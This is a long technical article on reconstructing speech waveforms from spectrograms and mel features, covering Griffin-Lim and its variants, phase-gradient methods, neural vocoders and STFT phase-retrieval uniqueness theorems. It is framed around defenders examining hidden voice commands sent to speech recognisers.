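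A claim by Abdullah and colleagues provides a better argument for the proposal. They say that attack audio and normal speech have virtually identical features, and conclude that a defence would have to act at or before the first processing steps, where the two still differ. One such defence checks for energy between 20 and 60 Hz, which loudspeakers produce but most human voices do not. If the features really were virtually identical, though, a sound rebuilt from them should resemble the ordinary command, and a person could understand it even though the model detected nothing unusual. However, blocks of about 1 millisecond, which hide speech best, also change the features considerably.

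## How is a waveform computed from a spectrogram that has no phase?

Programs that estimate a missing phase already exist, because speech synthesis needs the same step. Many synthesisers predict a mel spectrogram from text and then compute a waveform from it. Older methods search for a sound whose spectrogram matches the given one. They depend on the overlap between the spectrogram's frames, which preserves some information about the phase. Newer methods use a neural network trained on recordings of speech.

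### What overlapping frames reveal about phase

The four-sample signal 1, 2, 3, 5 is enough to show how overlap helps. If a new two-sample frame starts at every sample, and the window is rectangular, which leaves the samples unchanged, the frames are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5). The Fourier transform of two samples consists of their sum and their difference. Both are real, so the phase is only a plus or minus sign. Removing the signs leaves the magnitudes (3, 1), (5, 1) and (8, 2).

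The first pair, a sum of 3 and a difference of 1, means that the frame contains 1 and 2, in either order and possibly both negative. In the same way, the second pair means that the second frame contains 2 and 3. The last sample of the first frame is also the first sample of the second, so it must be 2, the only number the two frames have in common. The signal therefore begins 1, 2, 3, and the third frame, which contains 3 and 5, must end with 5. The only other signal with these magnitudes is the upside-down copy, −1, −2, −3, −5.

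In a typical recogniser, neighbouring frames share 240 of their 400 samples. If a program gives two neighbouring frames phases that place the same steady tone half a cycle apart, the two versions largely cancel in the shared samples, and the magnitudes of the resulting sound are too small. Wrong phases therefore produce wrong magnitudes. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* explains that the window also spreads each component over neighbouring frequencies, which links the phases of nearby bins.

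Engineers call an array of complex numbers consistent if it is the STFT of an actual signal, the definition used in *Fast Signal Reconstruction from Magnitude STFT Spectrogram Based on Spectrogram Consistency*. AudioLabs' *Signal Reconstruction* shows how easily an edit destroys consistency, using the example of a short tone with a spike in the middle. The edit sets the middle frame of the STFT to zero to remove the spike. The neighbouring frames still contain sound in the samples they share with the middle one, so when the program transforms the edited STFT back to a waveform and computes the STFT again, the middle frame is no longer zero.

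A set of magnitudes can also be impossible, if no phase makes it the spectrogram of an actual waveform. When a defender keeps the full magnitude spectrogram of a recording, a suitable phase does exist, because the recording has exactly those magnitudes, but finding that phase is difficult.

### The Griffin-Lim algorithm

Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published the standard method in 1984. It starts from target magnitudes $S(h,k)$, where $h$ is the first sample of a frame and $k$ is the frequency bin.

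1. Choose a phase for every entry, usually at random or zero, and combine it with the target magnitude.
2. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to each frame. This gives short pieces of sound $y_h$, which generally disagree where they overlap.
3. Merge the pieces into one signal.
4. Compute the STFT of this signal, keep its phases, put the target magnitudes back and return to step 2.

Step 3 uses the least-squares overlap-add formula. For a window $w$, sample $m$ of the signal is

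$$x_m=\frac{\sum_h w_{m-h}\,y_h(m-h)}{\sum_h w_{m-h}^2}.$$

Each sample of the waveform is a weighted average of the values that the overlapping pieces have at that point. Griffin and Lim showed that no other signal has an STFT closer, in total squared distance, to the array from which the pieces came.

The algorithm measures its success by how far the magnitudes of the signal's STFT, $|X(h,k)|$, are from the targets:

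$$E=\sum_{h,k}\bigl(|X(h,k)|-S(h,k)\bigr)^2.$$

This error never rises from one round to the next. Step 4 creates an array with the target magnitudes and the signal's phases. Of all arrays with those magnitudes, it is the closest to the signal's STFT, and its squared distance from that STFT is $E$. Overlap-add then finds the signal whose STFT is closest to this array, so the distance shrinks or stays the same. Updating the phases again cannot increase it.

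The error may nevertheless stop falling long before it reaches zero, as the four-sample signal shows. Suppose the program starts with plus signs everywhere. A frame with sum $s$ and difference $d$ contains the samples $(s+d)/2$ and $(s-d)/2$, so the three pieces are (2, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 3). With a rectangular window, overlap-add averages the samples where frames overlap. The second sample is the average of 1 and 3, and the third is the average of 2 and 5, so the first estimate of the signal is 2, 2, 3.5, 3.

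| Estimate | Signal | Sums and differences | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 2, 3.5, 3 | (4, 0), (5.5, −1.5), (6.5, 0.5) | 7 |
| Second | 2, 1.5, 4, 3 | (3.5, 0.5), (5.5, −2.5), (7, 1) | 5 |
| Third | 2, 1.5, 4, 3 | (3.5, 0.5), (5.5, −2.5), (7, 1) | 5 |

The first estimate has a difference of zero in its first frame. If the program treats this zero as positive, only the sign of the second frame's difference changes. The second estimate then has the same signs as the array that produced it, so every later round returns the same signal. If the program treats the zero as negative, it keeps returning 1, 2, 4, 3, with an error of 4. If it starts from the right signs, it returns 1, 2, 3, 5 immediately. With zeros treated as positive, only four of the 64 possible choices of the six starting signs lead to the signal or its upside-down copy, and two of those four are right from the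 start. A spectrogram can thus have a single solution that the algorithm usually misses.

Sun and Smith (2012), in *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization*, found the same problem in somewhat longer signals. They generated 20 random signals of 32 samples, ran Griffin-Lim on each from ten random starting points and kept the best result. With 21-sample windows, the algorithm recovered none of the signals when a new frame began every 10 samples, 13 when one began every 5, and all 20 when one began at every sample. With 5-sample windows, it recovered none even when a new frame began at every sample.

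Their own method recovered all 20 signals in that last case, so the magnitudes did contain enough information. It replaces the unknown signal with a table of the products of every pair of samples. This makes the problem convex, so the search can't get stuck on a false solution. But one second of speech at 16,000 samples a second would need a table with 256 million entries, so the method doesn't scale to ordinary recordings.

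*STFT Phase Retrieval* (2015) gives a more favourable account of Griffin-Lim, reporting that it finds the best solution in practice when frames overlap substantially, though without a theoretical guarantee. The frames of a typical recogniser overlap by 60%. In the test with 21-sample windows, that is closer to the overlap at which Griffin-Lim always failed (52%) than to the overlap at which it recovered 13 signals (76%).

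Sun and Smith's result is less of a problem for the defence than it seems, because they counted only practically exact recoveries of random numbers, while a listener needs only to understand the words. In *EffVOC* (Shi, Welker and colleagues, 2026), listeners rated rebuilt speech on a scale from 1 to 5. Speech rebuilt with 100 rounds of Griffin-Lim averaged 3.95, compared with 4.20 for the original recordings. The conditions were favourable, with 20-millisecond frames that overlapped by 75%.

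The remaining errors are audible. *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) describes extra reverberation and "phasiness" (a hollow, smeared quality), and attributes them to a poor choice of starting phase. In Aalto University's demonstration, the algorithm recovers a simple tone of about 35 cycles in 400 samples reasonably well, but gets stuck on one with fewer than three, which completes less than one cycle in each 100-sample frame.

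### Taking larger steps

Perraudin, Balazs and Søndergaard (2013), in *A Fast Griffin-Lim Algorithm*, improved the method by adding momentum. Let $c_n$ be the STFT after round $n$, and let $G$ stand for one full round, in which the program restores the target magnitudes, merges the frames and computes the STFT again. Ordinary Griffin-Lim computes $c_{n+1}=G(c_n)$. The fast version first continues in the direction of the last change:

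$$c_{n+1}=G\bigl(c_n+\alpha\,(c_n-c_{n-1})\bigr).$$

The recommended value is $\alpha=0.99$, because results improved as $\alpha$ approached 1 but the algorithm became unstable beyond that. Each round takes almost no more computation than before, because the transforms account for nearly all of it.

Momentum solves the four-sample example. In the first round, the difference in the third frame falls from 2 to 0.5. Ordinary Griffin-Lim keeps the positive sign, which is wrong. The fast version subtracts another 0.99 × 1.5, giving about −0.99, which has the right sign. In the first frame, the difference falls from 1 to 0, and momentum then takes it to −0.99. All six signs are now correct, and the second estimate is exactly 1, 2, 3, 5.

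The fast version doesn't always succeed, but in Perraudin and colleagues' tests it converged faster and to a smaller error, and it recovered one recording of 400 samples perfectly. The final error improved only slightly for spectrograms that they had altered so that no signal fitted exactly. The error can also rise temporarily, and they had no proof that the method converges. Nenov, Nguyen and colleagues published such a proof ten years later in *Accelerated Griffin-Lim algorithm* (2023), along with another momentum method. Convergence means that the estimates settle down, but they may not settle on the right sound.

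Other variants borrow from optics, where researchers also have to recover phase from measured intensities. *Beyond Griffin-Lim* (Peer, Welker and Gerkmann, 2022) combines Griffin-Lim with the Difference Map, an algorithm from optics, and reports faster convergence and better speech than with either alone.

### Computing phase from the slopes of the magnitudes

It is also possible to estimate the phase without repeated guessing. Průša, Balazs and Søndergaard (2016), in *A Non-iterative Method for (Re)Construction of Phase from STFT Magnitude*, use a relation that mathematicians have known since at least 1979. If the window is a Gaussian bell curve, the way the magnitude $M$ changes over time and frequency determines how the phase $\Phi$ changes:

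$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \omega}=-\lambda\,\frac{\partial \log M}{\partial t},\qquad
\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial t}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{\partial \log M}{\partial \omega}+2\pi\omega.$$

Here $t$ is time, $\omega$ is frequency in cycles per unit of time, and $\lambda$ sets the width of the window. A steady tone of frequency $\omega_0$, for example, produces a hump in the spectrum, with $\log M=-\pi\lambda(\omega-\omega_0)^2$ plus a constant. The slope of this hump, divided by $\lambda$, is $-2\pi(\omega-\omega_0)$, which gives each bin's distance from the peak. Adding $2\pi\omega$, as in the second equation, leaves $2\pi\omega_0$, so the phase advances at the tone's frequency even in the bins beside the peak.

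The program estimates the slopes from differences between neighbouring entries. It gives the strongest entry a phase of zero and works outwards, adding up the phase changes and always continuing from the strongest entry it has reached. Very weak entries get random phases because their slopes are unreliable. The equations are exact only for a continuous spectrogram with a Gaussian window, so coarse frames and other windows introduce errors.

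Průša and colleagues tested the method on 920 spoken sentences. When they turned the estimated phases into sound, its magnitudes differed from the targets by 4.3% with a Gaussian window and 5.6% with the more common Hann window. An earlier single-pass method, which treats sound as a set of slowly changing tones, was off by about 19% with the Hann window. The best iterative algorithms needed about 20 rounds to match the new method's accuracy, while the new method took as long as 2 to 10 rounds of Griffin-Lim, depending on the window. Starting the iterative algorithms from the new method's phases gave the best results overall.

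The test used 64-millisecond frames that overlapped by 87.5%, so the method would probably do worse on a recogniser's shorter and more widely spaced frames. Průša and colleagues also mention that their program is very slow on noise, which would slow down a defender examining commands that sound like noise.

With all these methods, the rebuilt speech may have a very different waveform from the original even when it sounds good, because each frame and each frequency can end up with its own phase shift. A defender should therefore judge a reconstruction by listening to it or by comparing spectrograms, not by subtracting one waveform from the other.

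### The extra step for mel features

All the methods so far need a magnitude for every frequency bin. Most recognisers keep only mel bands, so a defender who has only the recogniser's features must first estimate the full magnitude spectrogram. After undoing the logarithm, the program looks for magnitudes $Y$ that would give the observed mel values $M$ when multiplied by the matrix of band weights $E$:

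$$\min_{Y\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert EY-M\rVert^2.$$

The condition $Y\ge 0$ is needed because a magnitude can't be negative. *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency of Full-band Magnitude and Phase* (2023) describes this way of estimating magnitudes as the usual procedure, used for example in the audio package Librosa. A phase reconstruction method such as Griffin-Lim then turns the estimated magnitudes into a waveform.

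With 80 bands and 201 bins, each frame gives 80 equations for 201 unknowns, so many spectra fit equally well. The uncertainty is greatest at high frequencies, where the bands are widest. A common shortcut, the pseudo-inverse, gives the spectrum with the least total energy. That spectrum is a sum of the triangular band shapes, so it can't contain detail finer than a band. The fine lines of the spectrum disappear at high frequencies, but the formants remain.

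The estimate also causes trouble for the phase step, because the program treats each frame separately and the estimated magnitudes of neighbouring frames may not fit together. When they don't, no sound has exactly this spectrogram. Griffin-Lim still returns the closest match it can find, but according to *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018), it may never produce good audio from artificially created magnitudes, however many rounds it runs.

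If the recogniser uses MFCCs, the defender first has to fill in the missing coefficients with zeros and invert the cosine transform, which gives an even smoother band profile.

### Neural vocoders

A neural vocoder turns features into a waveform in one pass, and can usually start from mel bands directly. In the most common design, developers train two networks against each other. The generator produces waveforms, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real recordings. *Parallel WaveGAN* (2019) is an early example. *Improved parallel WaveGAN vocoder with perceptually weighted spectrogram loss* (2021) gives the quantity that its generator learns to minimise:

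$$L_G=L_{\text{stft}}+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term of the generator's loss compares the spectrogram of the generated sound with that of the real recording, using several frame lengths. The second is small when the discriminator classifies the generated sound as real. The generator therefore learns to produce sound that both matches the spectrogram and resembles the recordings in its training data.

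*HiFi-GAN* (Kong, Kim and Bae, 2020) uses the same principle with discriminators that detect repeating patterns of different lengths, since voiced speech is largely periodic. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) reports that HiFi-GAN's training gives a weight of 45 to the match between mel spectrograms and a weight of 2 to a term that compares the discriminators' internal responses to real and generated speech.

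These programs are fast. *Parallel WaveGAN* reports generating speech more than 28 times faster than real time, at a sampling rate of 24,000 samples a second. A program by Kong and colleagues ran at about 168 times real time on one graphics processor, and a smaller version ran at 13 times real time on an ordinary processor. At that last speed, an hour of logged commands would take less than five minutes.

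Shi and colleagues compared their own small vocoder with Griffin-Lim on speakers who were not in the vocoder's training data. They collected ratings and also computed PESQ, an automatic measure of quality that compares the rebuilt speech with the original.

| Method | Input | Delay | PESQ | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | – | – | 4.64 | 4.20 |
| Griffin-Lim, 100 rounds | magnitudes | whole recording | 4.34 | 3.95 |
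| Low-delay Griffin-Lim, 100 rounds | magnitudes | 20 ms | 3.49 | 2.44 |
| EffVOC | magnitudes | 20 ms | 4.24 | 4.17 |
| EffVOC | 80 mel bands | 20 ms | 4.21 | 4.15 |

Griffin-Lim's quality drops sharply when it processes live audio without waiting for the rest of the recording. A low-delay version based on the Difference Map did only slightly better, with a rating of 2.76. A system that checks commands as they arrive would therefore need a vocoder, but this limitation doesn't affect someone examining stored commands.

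Listeners rated the vocoder almost as highly with mel bands as with full magnitudes, although the mel version had only 80 numbers per frame instead of 257. The network must have filled in much of the missing detail from what it had learned about speech. But its task was easier than reconstructing audio from a recogniser's features, because a new frame started every 5 milliseconds. The 80 bands therefore gave 16,000 numbers a second, as many as there were audio samples. A recogniser that takes a frame every 10 milliseconds keeps half as many.

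Other recent work combines the old and new approaches. *GLA-Grad++* (2025) uses Griffin-Lim to guide a diffusion model, a network that starts with noise and removes it step by step. *PhaseGAN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the pseudo-inverse to the mel bands, then uses one network to refine the resulting magnitudes and a second to generate the phase. The second network isn't trained to copy the true phase, because several different phases can sound the same. PhaseGAN has 1.6 million parameters and HiFi-GAN has 13.9 million, but listeners gave them almost the same rating (4.26 and 4.23).

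### Fitting the numbers or sounding like speech

For a defender, the main difference between the two approaches is how they handle unusual input. Griffin-Lim has no model of speech, so it processes a vowel, a slammed door and a hidden command in the same way. It adjusts the waveform over several rounds to fit the spectrogram, comparing the two in each round. A vocoder such as HiFi-GAN generates the waveform in a single pass and never compares it with the spectrogram. Where the features are consistent with more than one sound, its output tends to resemble its training speech, and this may happen even where the features indicate a different sound.

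Zhang and colleagues trained HiFi-GAN on a single English speaker and then tested it on other voices and Mandarin singing, which gives an idea of the size of this effect.

| Test material | PESQ | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| The training speaker | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Unseen English speakers | 2.58 | 3.89 |
| Mandarin singing | 2.30 | 4.01 |

On singing, the output was much less faithful to the original, yet listeners rated it nearly as natural as before. They heard it without the original, so they couldn't judge how faithful it was. The three sets of ratings come from different material, and the singing had only five listeners, so small differences mean little. Training on a single voice also exaggerates the problem. But hidden commands are likely to be at least as unfamiliar to a vocoder as singing, and a defender can't assume that natural-sounding output is accurate.

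Either Griffin-Lim or a vocoder could mislead the defender. If the attacker's alterations smeared a vowel across several mel bands, Griffin-Lim would reproduce the smear, and the listener might not understand the word. A vocoder might turn the smear into a clean vowel, which could be the right one or a different one. It could also drop part of the original sound. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* that resynthesis with HiFi-GAN reduced the accuracy of one inaudible watermark from 99.9% to chance level, although other combinations of watermark and vocoder preserved much more of the accuracy.

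Griffin-Lim's error is a sum of squared differences, so faint entries contribute little compared with strong ones. Sun and Smith point out that the ear responds more to ratios. For a target value of 0.1, an estimate of 0.01 has a smaller squared error than an estimate of 0.2, even though the first is ten times too small and the second is only twice too large. This may be why Shi and colleagues' vocoder was much closer to the originals than Griffin-Lim on a logarithmic measure of spectral distance, even though Griffin-Lim had the better PESQ score.

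A defender can check the output of either method by passing it through the recogniser's front end and comparing the new features with the stored ones. A large difference means the method has changed something the recogniser received. If the features match, the output would have given the recogniser the same input, but other sounds may match just as well.

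## When does a spectrogram determine a single sound?

How many sounds share a spectrogram depends on how much the frames overlap and on what the front end does to the magnitudes afterwards. With enough overlap, almost every sound shares its full magnitude spectrogram only with the copy that has every sample's sign flipped, so the spectrogram is nearly one-to-one. "Almost every" means that a sound whose samples were drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions include recordings with silent pauses. Mel features are far from one-to-one because they contain too few numbers.

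### From sixteen candidates to two

The four-sample signal 1, 2, 3, 5 also shows how much the overlap contributes. Without the overlapping middle frame, the front end keeps only the magnitudes of (1, 2) and (3, 5). Swapping the two samples in a pair or flipping both their signs leaves its magnitudes unchanged, so each pair has four possible versions. Any version of the first pair can go with any version of the second, so 4 × 4 = 16 signals have these magnitudes.

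The middle frame contains the second and third samples. In the true signal, their sum has size 5 and their difference has size 1. The table gives these two sizes for all 16 candidates, with the first two samples on the left and the last two along the top.

| | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | −3, −5 | −5, −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | **5 and 1** | 7 and 3 | 1 and 5 | 3 and 7 |
| 2, 1 | 4 and 2 | 6 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 4 and 6 |
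| −1, −2 | 1 and 5 | 3 and 7 | **5 and 1** | 7 and 3 |
| −2, −1 | 2 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 4 and 2 | 6 and 4 |

Only the signal and its negative remain. Either magnitude alone would have ruled out the other candidates, so five magnitudes determine these four samples up to an overall sign.

This doesn't work for every signal. If the second sample is 0 instead of 2, the signals 1, 0, 3, 5 and 1, 0, −3, −5 have the same magnitudes in all three frames. The first two frames share only the zero, so the magnitudes don't fix the sign of the 1 relative to the samples after it. Signals without zeros can fail as well. In both 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 2, 1, every frame contains a 1 and a 2, so the magnitudes are identical. A partial frame containing only the first sample would tell them apart. Changing the last sample of 1, 2, 1, 2 to 2.01 also makes the signal unique, because this kind of failure requires sample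 values to match exactly.

### What the theorems require

Let $T$ be the number of samples in the recording, $W$ the length of a frame and $L$ the step from one frame to the next. For one second of audio in a typical recogniser, $T=16{,}000$, $W=400$ and $L=160$.

In *Signal reconstruction from the short-time Fourier transform magnitude* (1982), Nawab, Quatieri and Lim gave conditions that guarantee a unique signal and described them as very mild for speech. The usual reference is their longer 1983 journal paper. In *Sparse Phase Retrieval from Short-Time Fourier Measurements* (2014), Eldar, Sidorenko and colleagues covered the case in which a new frame starts at every sample. In *STFT Phase Retrieval* (2016), Jaganathan, Eldar and Hassibi restated the 1983 result and added a theorem of their own.

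| Result | Signals covered | Frame length and step | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nawab, Quatieri and Lim, 1983 | all signals without zeros | $2L\le W\le T/2$ | somebody already knows the first $L$ samples |
| Same paper | signals with at most $W-2L$ zeros in a row | $2L\le W\le T/2$ | somebody already knows $L$ samples, starting from the first non-zero one |
| Eldar and colleagues | all signals without zeros | $L=1$, $2\le W\le (T+1)/2$ | $W-1$ and $T$ have no common factor; the transform of the squared window has no zeros |
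| *STFT Phase Retrieval* | almost all signals without zeros | $L<W\le T/2$ | none |
| Same paper | almost all signals with fewer than $\min(W-L,\,L)$ zeros in a row | $L<W\le T/2$ | the result may also be shifted in time |

The table leaves out two conditions. The window must have no zeros within the frame, except in the result for $L=1$, which has its own condition. All the results also assume magnitudes at $2W$ or more frequencies per frame.

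The fourth row comes closest to the claim that a spectrogram is nearly one-to-one, since it requires no prior knowledge and almost no overlap. *Phase Retrieval* (2015), an overview of the field, even notes that the amount of overlap doesn't matter. The proof works like the four-sample example. A frame's magnitudes allow at most $2^W$ versions of that frame, apart from an overall phase, so each sample in it has only finitely many possible sizes. The next frame gives a second finite list for any sample the two frames share. In the example, the first frame allows the second sample to have size 1 or 2, and the middle frame allows 2 or 3. For almost all signals, the two lists have only one size in common. This determines each frame up to its overall phase, and the shared samples then fix the frames' phases relative to one another.

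A typical recogniser, with frames that overlap by 60%, satisfies the conditions on length and step. Other conditions fit less well. Common windows fall to zero at the ends of the frame, but this is harmless because one can drop the zero samples and treat the frame as slightly shorter. The theorem is also about complex signals, whereas sound samples are real numbers. Real signals have measure zero among the complex ones, so all recordings could be exceptions to the theorem. The counting in the proof looks as if it would carry over to real signals, so the gap is probably more in the wording than in the mathematics.

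The number of frequencies is a more serious problem. The theorem requires 800 frequencies for a 400-sample frame, but a recogniser that applies a 400-point transform has half of them. With 800 points, the magnitudes determine the frame's autocorrelation, which consists of 400 sums. Each sum $a_m$ adds the products of all pairs of samples $m$ apart. The 400-point transform has only 201 distinct magnitudes, which determine the sums in pairs, as $a_m+a_{400-m}$. A continuous range of frames, instead of a finite list, then fits the magnitudes, and the first step of the proof fails.

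A front-end designer could easily fix this by adding 400 zeros to each frame before the transform, which halves the frequency spacing from 40 to 20 Hz. The extra frequencies contain new information when the phase is unavailable, although they would be redundant with it.

Having $2W$ frequencies is sufficient but not always necessary. The four-sample example has only two frequencies per frame, while the theorem requires four. Jaganathan and his co-authors also ran simulations on random complex signals of 32 samples, using the same kind of convex method as Sun and Smith. Recovery worked with fewer than $2W$ frequencies, as long as there were at least $4L$. For a step of 160 samples that would be 640, which is more than a recogniser's 400. It is therefore plausible that ordinary recogniser magnitudes determine a single sound, but these theorems don't prove it.

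### What the cited review supports

Travers and colleagues cite Sturmel and Daudet for the bijection. Hollomey (2014), in *Real Time Spectrogram Inversion*, summarises what Sturmel and Daudet wrote about uniqueness. They start from the conditions of Nawab and his co-authors and object to two of them, the known opening samples and the limit on consecutive zeros. Hollomey reports that they regard both as consequences of how the 1983 method rebuilds a signal piece by piece, and as neither necessary nor sufficient in many cases.

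This criticism applies to one set of conditions and doesn't supply a better one, so it gives little support to the word "bijection". The theorems come close to supporting the weaker claim that, for almost all sounds without long silences, the only other sound with the same spectrogram is the same waveform turned upside down.

### Spectrograms sampled on a grid

Mathematicians have also studied the problem for continuous signals, often with a Gaussian window, in which case the STFT is called the Gabor transform. Its magnitude at every time and frequency determines any signal of finite energy up to an overall phase. This guarantee no longer holds when the magnitude is known only on a grid of times and frequencies, as it is on a computer.

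In *Phase retrieval from sampled Gabor transform magnitudes* (2020), Alaifari and Wellershoff constructed pairs of different signals that have the same magnitudes on a grid when the window is Gaussian. The magnitudes still match however fine the grid becomes in one direction. In *On foundational discretization barriers in STFT phase retrieval* (2021), Grohs and Liehr proved that such pairs exist for any window and any regular grid. Their construction adds up copies of the time-reversed window at regular intervals, each with its own complex weight. Changing the signs of the weights' imaginary parts gives a different signal with the same sampled magnitudes. If the window is real and the grid is rectangular, as in a speech recogniser, they also find pairs of real signals.

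With phase, a sufficiently dense grid can determine every signal. Without it, no grid is dense enough for all signals, as *Non-uniqueness theory in sampled STFT phase retrieval* (2022) emphasises. The theorems in the table are consistent with this because they cover only recordings with a fixed, finite number of samples. Limiting the duration also helps with continuous signals. *On a dense set of functions determined by sampled Gabor magnitude* (Wellershoff, 2025) cites a result that a signal lasting $D$ seconds is uniquely determined by its Gabor magnitudes in just two frames, at frequencies $1/(2D)$ apart. For a one-second recording, that spacing would be 0.5 Hz. A recogniser has 100 frames, but its frequencies are 40 Hz apart.

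Even among unlimited signals, the exceptions are mixed in with the uniquely determined signals. *On the connection between uniqueness from samples and stability in Gabor phase* (2022) shows that every finite-energy signal has exceptions arbitrarily close to it. Wellershoff proves that every signal also has uniquely determined signals arbitrarily close to it if the grid has more than one point per unit of time-frequency area. A recogniser with steps of 10 milliseconds and 40 Hz has 2.5 points per unit, although its window usually isn't Gaussian. It is still an open question which of the two sets is larger, in a suitable sense.

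Uniqueness alone is therefore of limited practical value. The magnitudes of the signal 1, 2, 1, 2.01 determine it uniquely, but they differ from those of 2, 1, 2, 1 by at most 0.01, and rounding could hide that difference.

Recent work has looked for better windows and grids. *On the Injectivity of STFT Phase Retrieval with super-exponential decaying window function* (Guan and Okoudjou, 2025) extends known sufficient conditions from the Gaussian to other windows whose Fourier transforms fall off very quickly. *STFT Phase Retrieval with Two Window Functions* (2026) proves uniqueness for spectrograms computed with two windows, and *Algorithmic Implementation of Multi-Window STFT Phase Retrieval* (2026) gives algorithms for this approach. The latter also cites a result that, with a single rectangular window, the whole continuous spectrogram determines any signal that has no silent gap of the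 window's length or longer. A defender who designs the logging could store spectrograms computed with two windows, but a recogniser normally computes only one spectrogram.

### Nearly equal spectrograms

For any window of finite length, a long enough silence can make the spectrogram ambiguous. Suppose a recording consists of a word $x_1$, a silence longer than one frame and another word $x_2$. No frame contains parts of both words, so $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ have the same spectrogram. Most signals with $W$ zeros in a row are ambiguous for this reason. In a recogniser with 25-millisecond frames, 400 zero samples are enough. With ten words separated by nine such pauses, 512 different waveforms share a spectrogram, counting each waveform and its negative as one.

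A microphone rarely records exact silence, but a nearly silent gap has almost the same effect. Alaifari and Grohs (2018), in *Gabor phase retrieval is severely ill-posed*, measured this with two signals made of Gaussian bumps at times $-a$ and $a$:

$$f_a^{\pm}(t)=e^{-\pi(t+a)^2}\pm e^{-\pi(t-a)^2}.$$

The two signals are equally far apart for every $a$, even if one may flip the sign of either. Their spectrograms become almost identical as the gap grows. If $A$ and $B$ are the contributions of the two bumps to one entry of the STFT, the magnitudes for the two signals are $|A+B|$ and $|A-B|$, and these satisfy

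$$\bigl|\,|A+B|-|A-B|\,\bigr|\le 2\min(|A|,|B|).$$

The magnitudes can therefore differ noticeably only where both bumps are present. Alaifari and Grohs prove that the total difference between the spectrograms is at most a constant times $e^{-ka^2}$, for any $k$ below $\pi/2$, so doubling the gap quadruples the exponent. To apply this roughly to speech, let one unit of time be 12.5 milliseconds, the effective width of a 25-millisecond Hann window. Ignoring the constant, the bound is then about 0.002 for bumps 50 milliseconds apart and less than a millionth for bumps 75 milliseconds apart. For comparison, the relative rounding step of a 16-bit recording is about 30 millionths.

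Uniqueness and stability are thus separate properties. The complete Gabor spectrogram distinguishes these two signals in principle, but a tiny error in the magnitudes can turn one into the other. Making the algorithm prefer smooth or simple signals doesn't help, since both are smooth and equally simple.

*Stability estimates for phase retrieval from discrete Gabor measurements* (2019) points out that phase retrieval with finitely many unknowns is always stable when the solution is unique. This guarantees little in practice, because the factor that amplifies errors in the magnitudes may grow exponentially with the number of unknowns, and a one-second recording sampled at 16 kHz has 16,000 unknowns.

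Disconnected spectrograms appear to be the only source of this instability, at least for the full Gabor transform. *Stable Gabor Phase Retrieval and Spectral Clustering* (Grohs and Rathmair, 2017) relates the stability of a signal to the Cheeger constant of its spectrogram, which measures how easily the spectrogram can be cut in two. The constant is the smallest ratio, over all possible cuts, of the spectrogram's strength along the cut to its strength on the weaker side. A low constant means that a nearly silent channel separates two strong regions, which could be two words or two tones far apart in pitch. Their later paper, *Stable Gabor phase retrieval for multivariate functions* (2019), describes all instabilities as being of this disconnected type.

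A natural remedy is to recover each strong region up to its own phase, rather than requiring one phase for the whole signal. Alaifari and Grohs note that their pair of bumps becomes stable under this looser standard. It is usually good enough for a human listener.

### Which differences can people hear?

Flipping the sign of the waveform on one side of a pause is as inaudible as flipping it for the whole recording, because each word keeps its shape and the ear cannot compare signs across the silence. All 512 waveforms in the ten-word example would sound the same.

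A very short sound surrounded by silence can also be ambiguous. With a rectangular window and frames that are a whole number of steps long, a 2-millisecond click can move by up to 8 milliseconds within a 10-millisecond step without changing any magnitude. Listeners are unlikely to notice a shift that small. Playing the click backwards also leaves the magnitudes unchanged. Smooth windows reduce the ambiguity because they weight the click differently at each position.

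Separate phases for regions at different pitches are a little more noticeable. They can change the tone quality of a voice but should rarely affect the words, since speech remained intelligible when Broussard and colleagues scrambled its phases in 30-millisecond segments.

An algorithm can cause an audible error by mixing two solutions that sound the same, such as $x$ and $-x$. Hollomey describes this as stagnation, in which the algorithm gets stuck between the phases of $x$ and those of $-x$. If it reconstructs one stretch of a vowel as $x$ and the next as $-x$, the two partly cancel in the frames where they meet. Hollomey attributes the largest reconstruction errors to this effect and reports that it gets worse as frequency increases.

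The theorems do not guarantee that two signals with the same spectrogram will sound alike. The pairs from Grohs and Liehr are mathematical constructions, and nobody seems to have tested how different such pairs can sound. But in speech with natural pauses, the main ambiguities are in the relative sign and phase of separate regions, and a reconstruction can get those wrong while preserving every word.

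### Counting numbers per sample

The number of magnitudes a recogniser computes, relative to the number of audio samples, is close to the minimum at which they could determine a single sound. The number of mel features is below that minimum.

Balan, Casazza and Edidin, in *On signal reconstruction without noisy phase*, worked out how many magnitudes it takes to fix a real signal up to its sign. Each of their measurements multiplies the signal's samples by a fixed list of real numbers, adds the products and drops the sign. For $N$ samples and lists without special coincidences, they proved that

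- $2N-1$ magnitudes are enough to fix every signal,
- $2N-2$ or fewer never fix every signal, whatever the lists,
- more than $N$ are enough for almost all signals.

The limit of $2N-2$ can be proved by splitting the lists into two groups of at most $N-1$ each. Because each group has fewer than $N$ lists, some non-zero signal $u$ makes every measurement in the first group zero, and some non-zero signal $v$ does the same for the second. Each measurement of $u+v$ or $u-v$ therefore depends on only one of the two signals, so $u+v$ and $u-v$ give measurements of the same size. The silent pause is an example, with $u$ and $v$ as the words on either side. The ambiguity there remains however many frequencies the STFT frames contain, so a large number of measurements does not guarantee a single sound.

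In a recogniser that starts a new frame every 160 samples, the counts are as follows.

| Features | Numbers per frame | Numbers per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitudes, 800-point transform | 401 | 2.51 |
| Magnitudes, 400-point transform | 201 | 1.26 |
| 128 mel bands | 128 | 0.80 |
| 80 mel bands | 80 | 0.50 |
| Cepstral coefficients | 13 | 0.08 |

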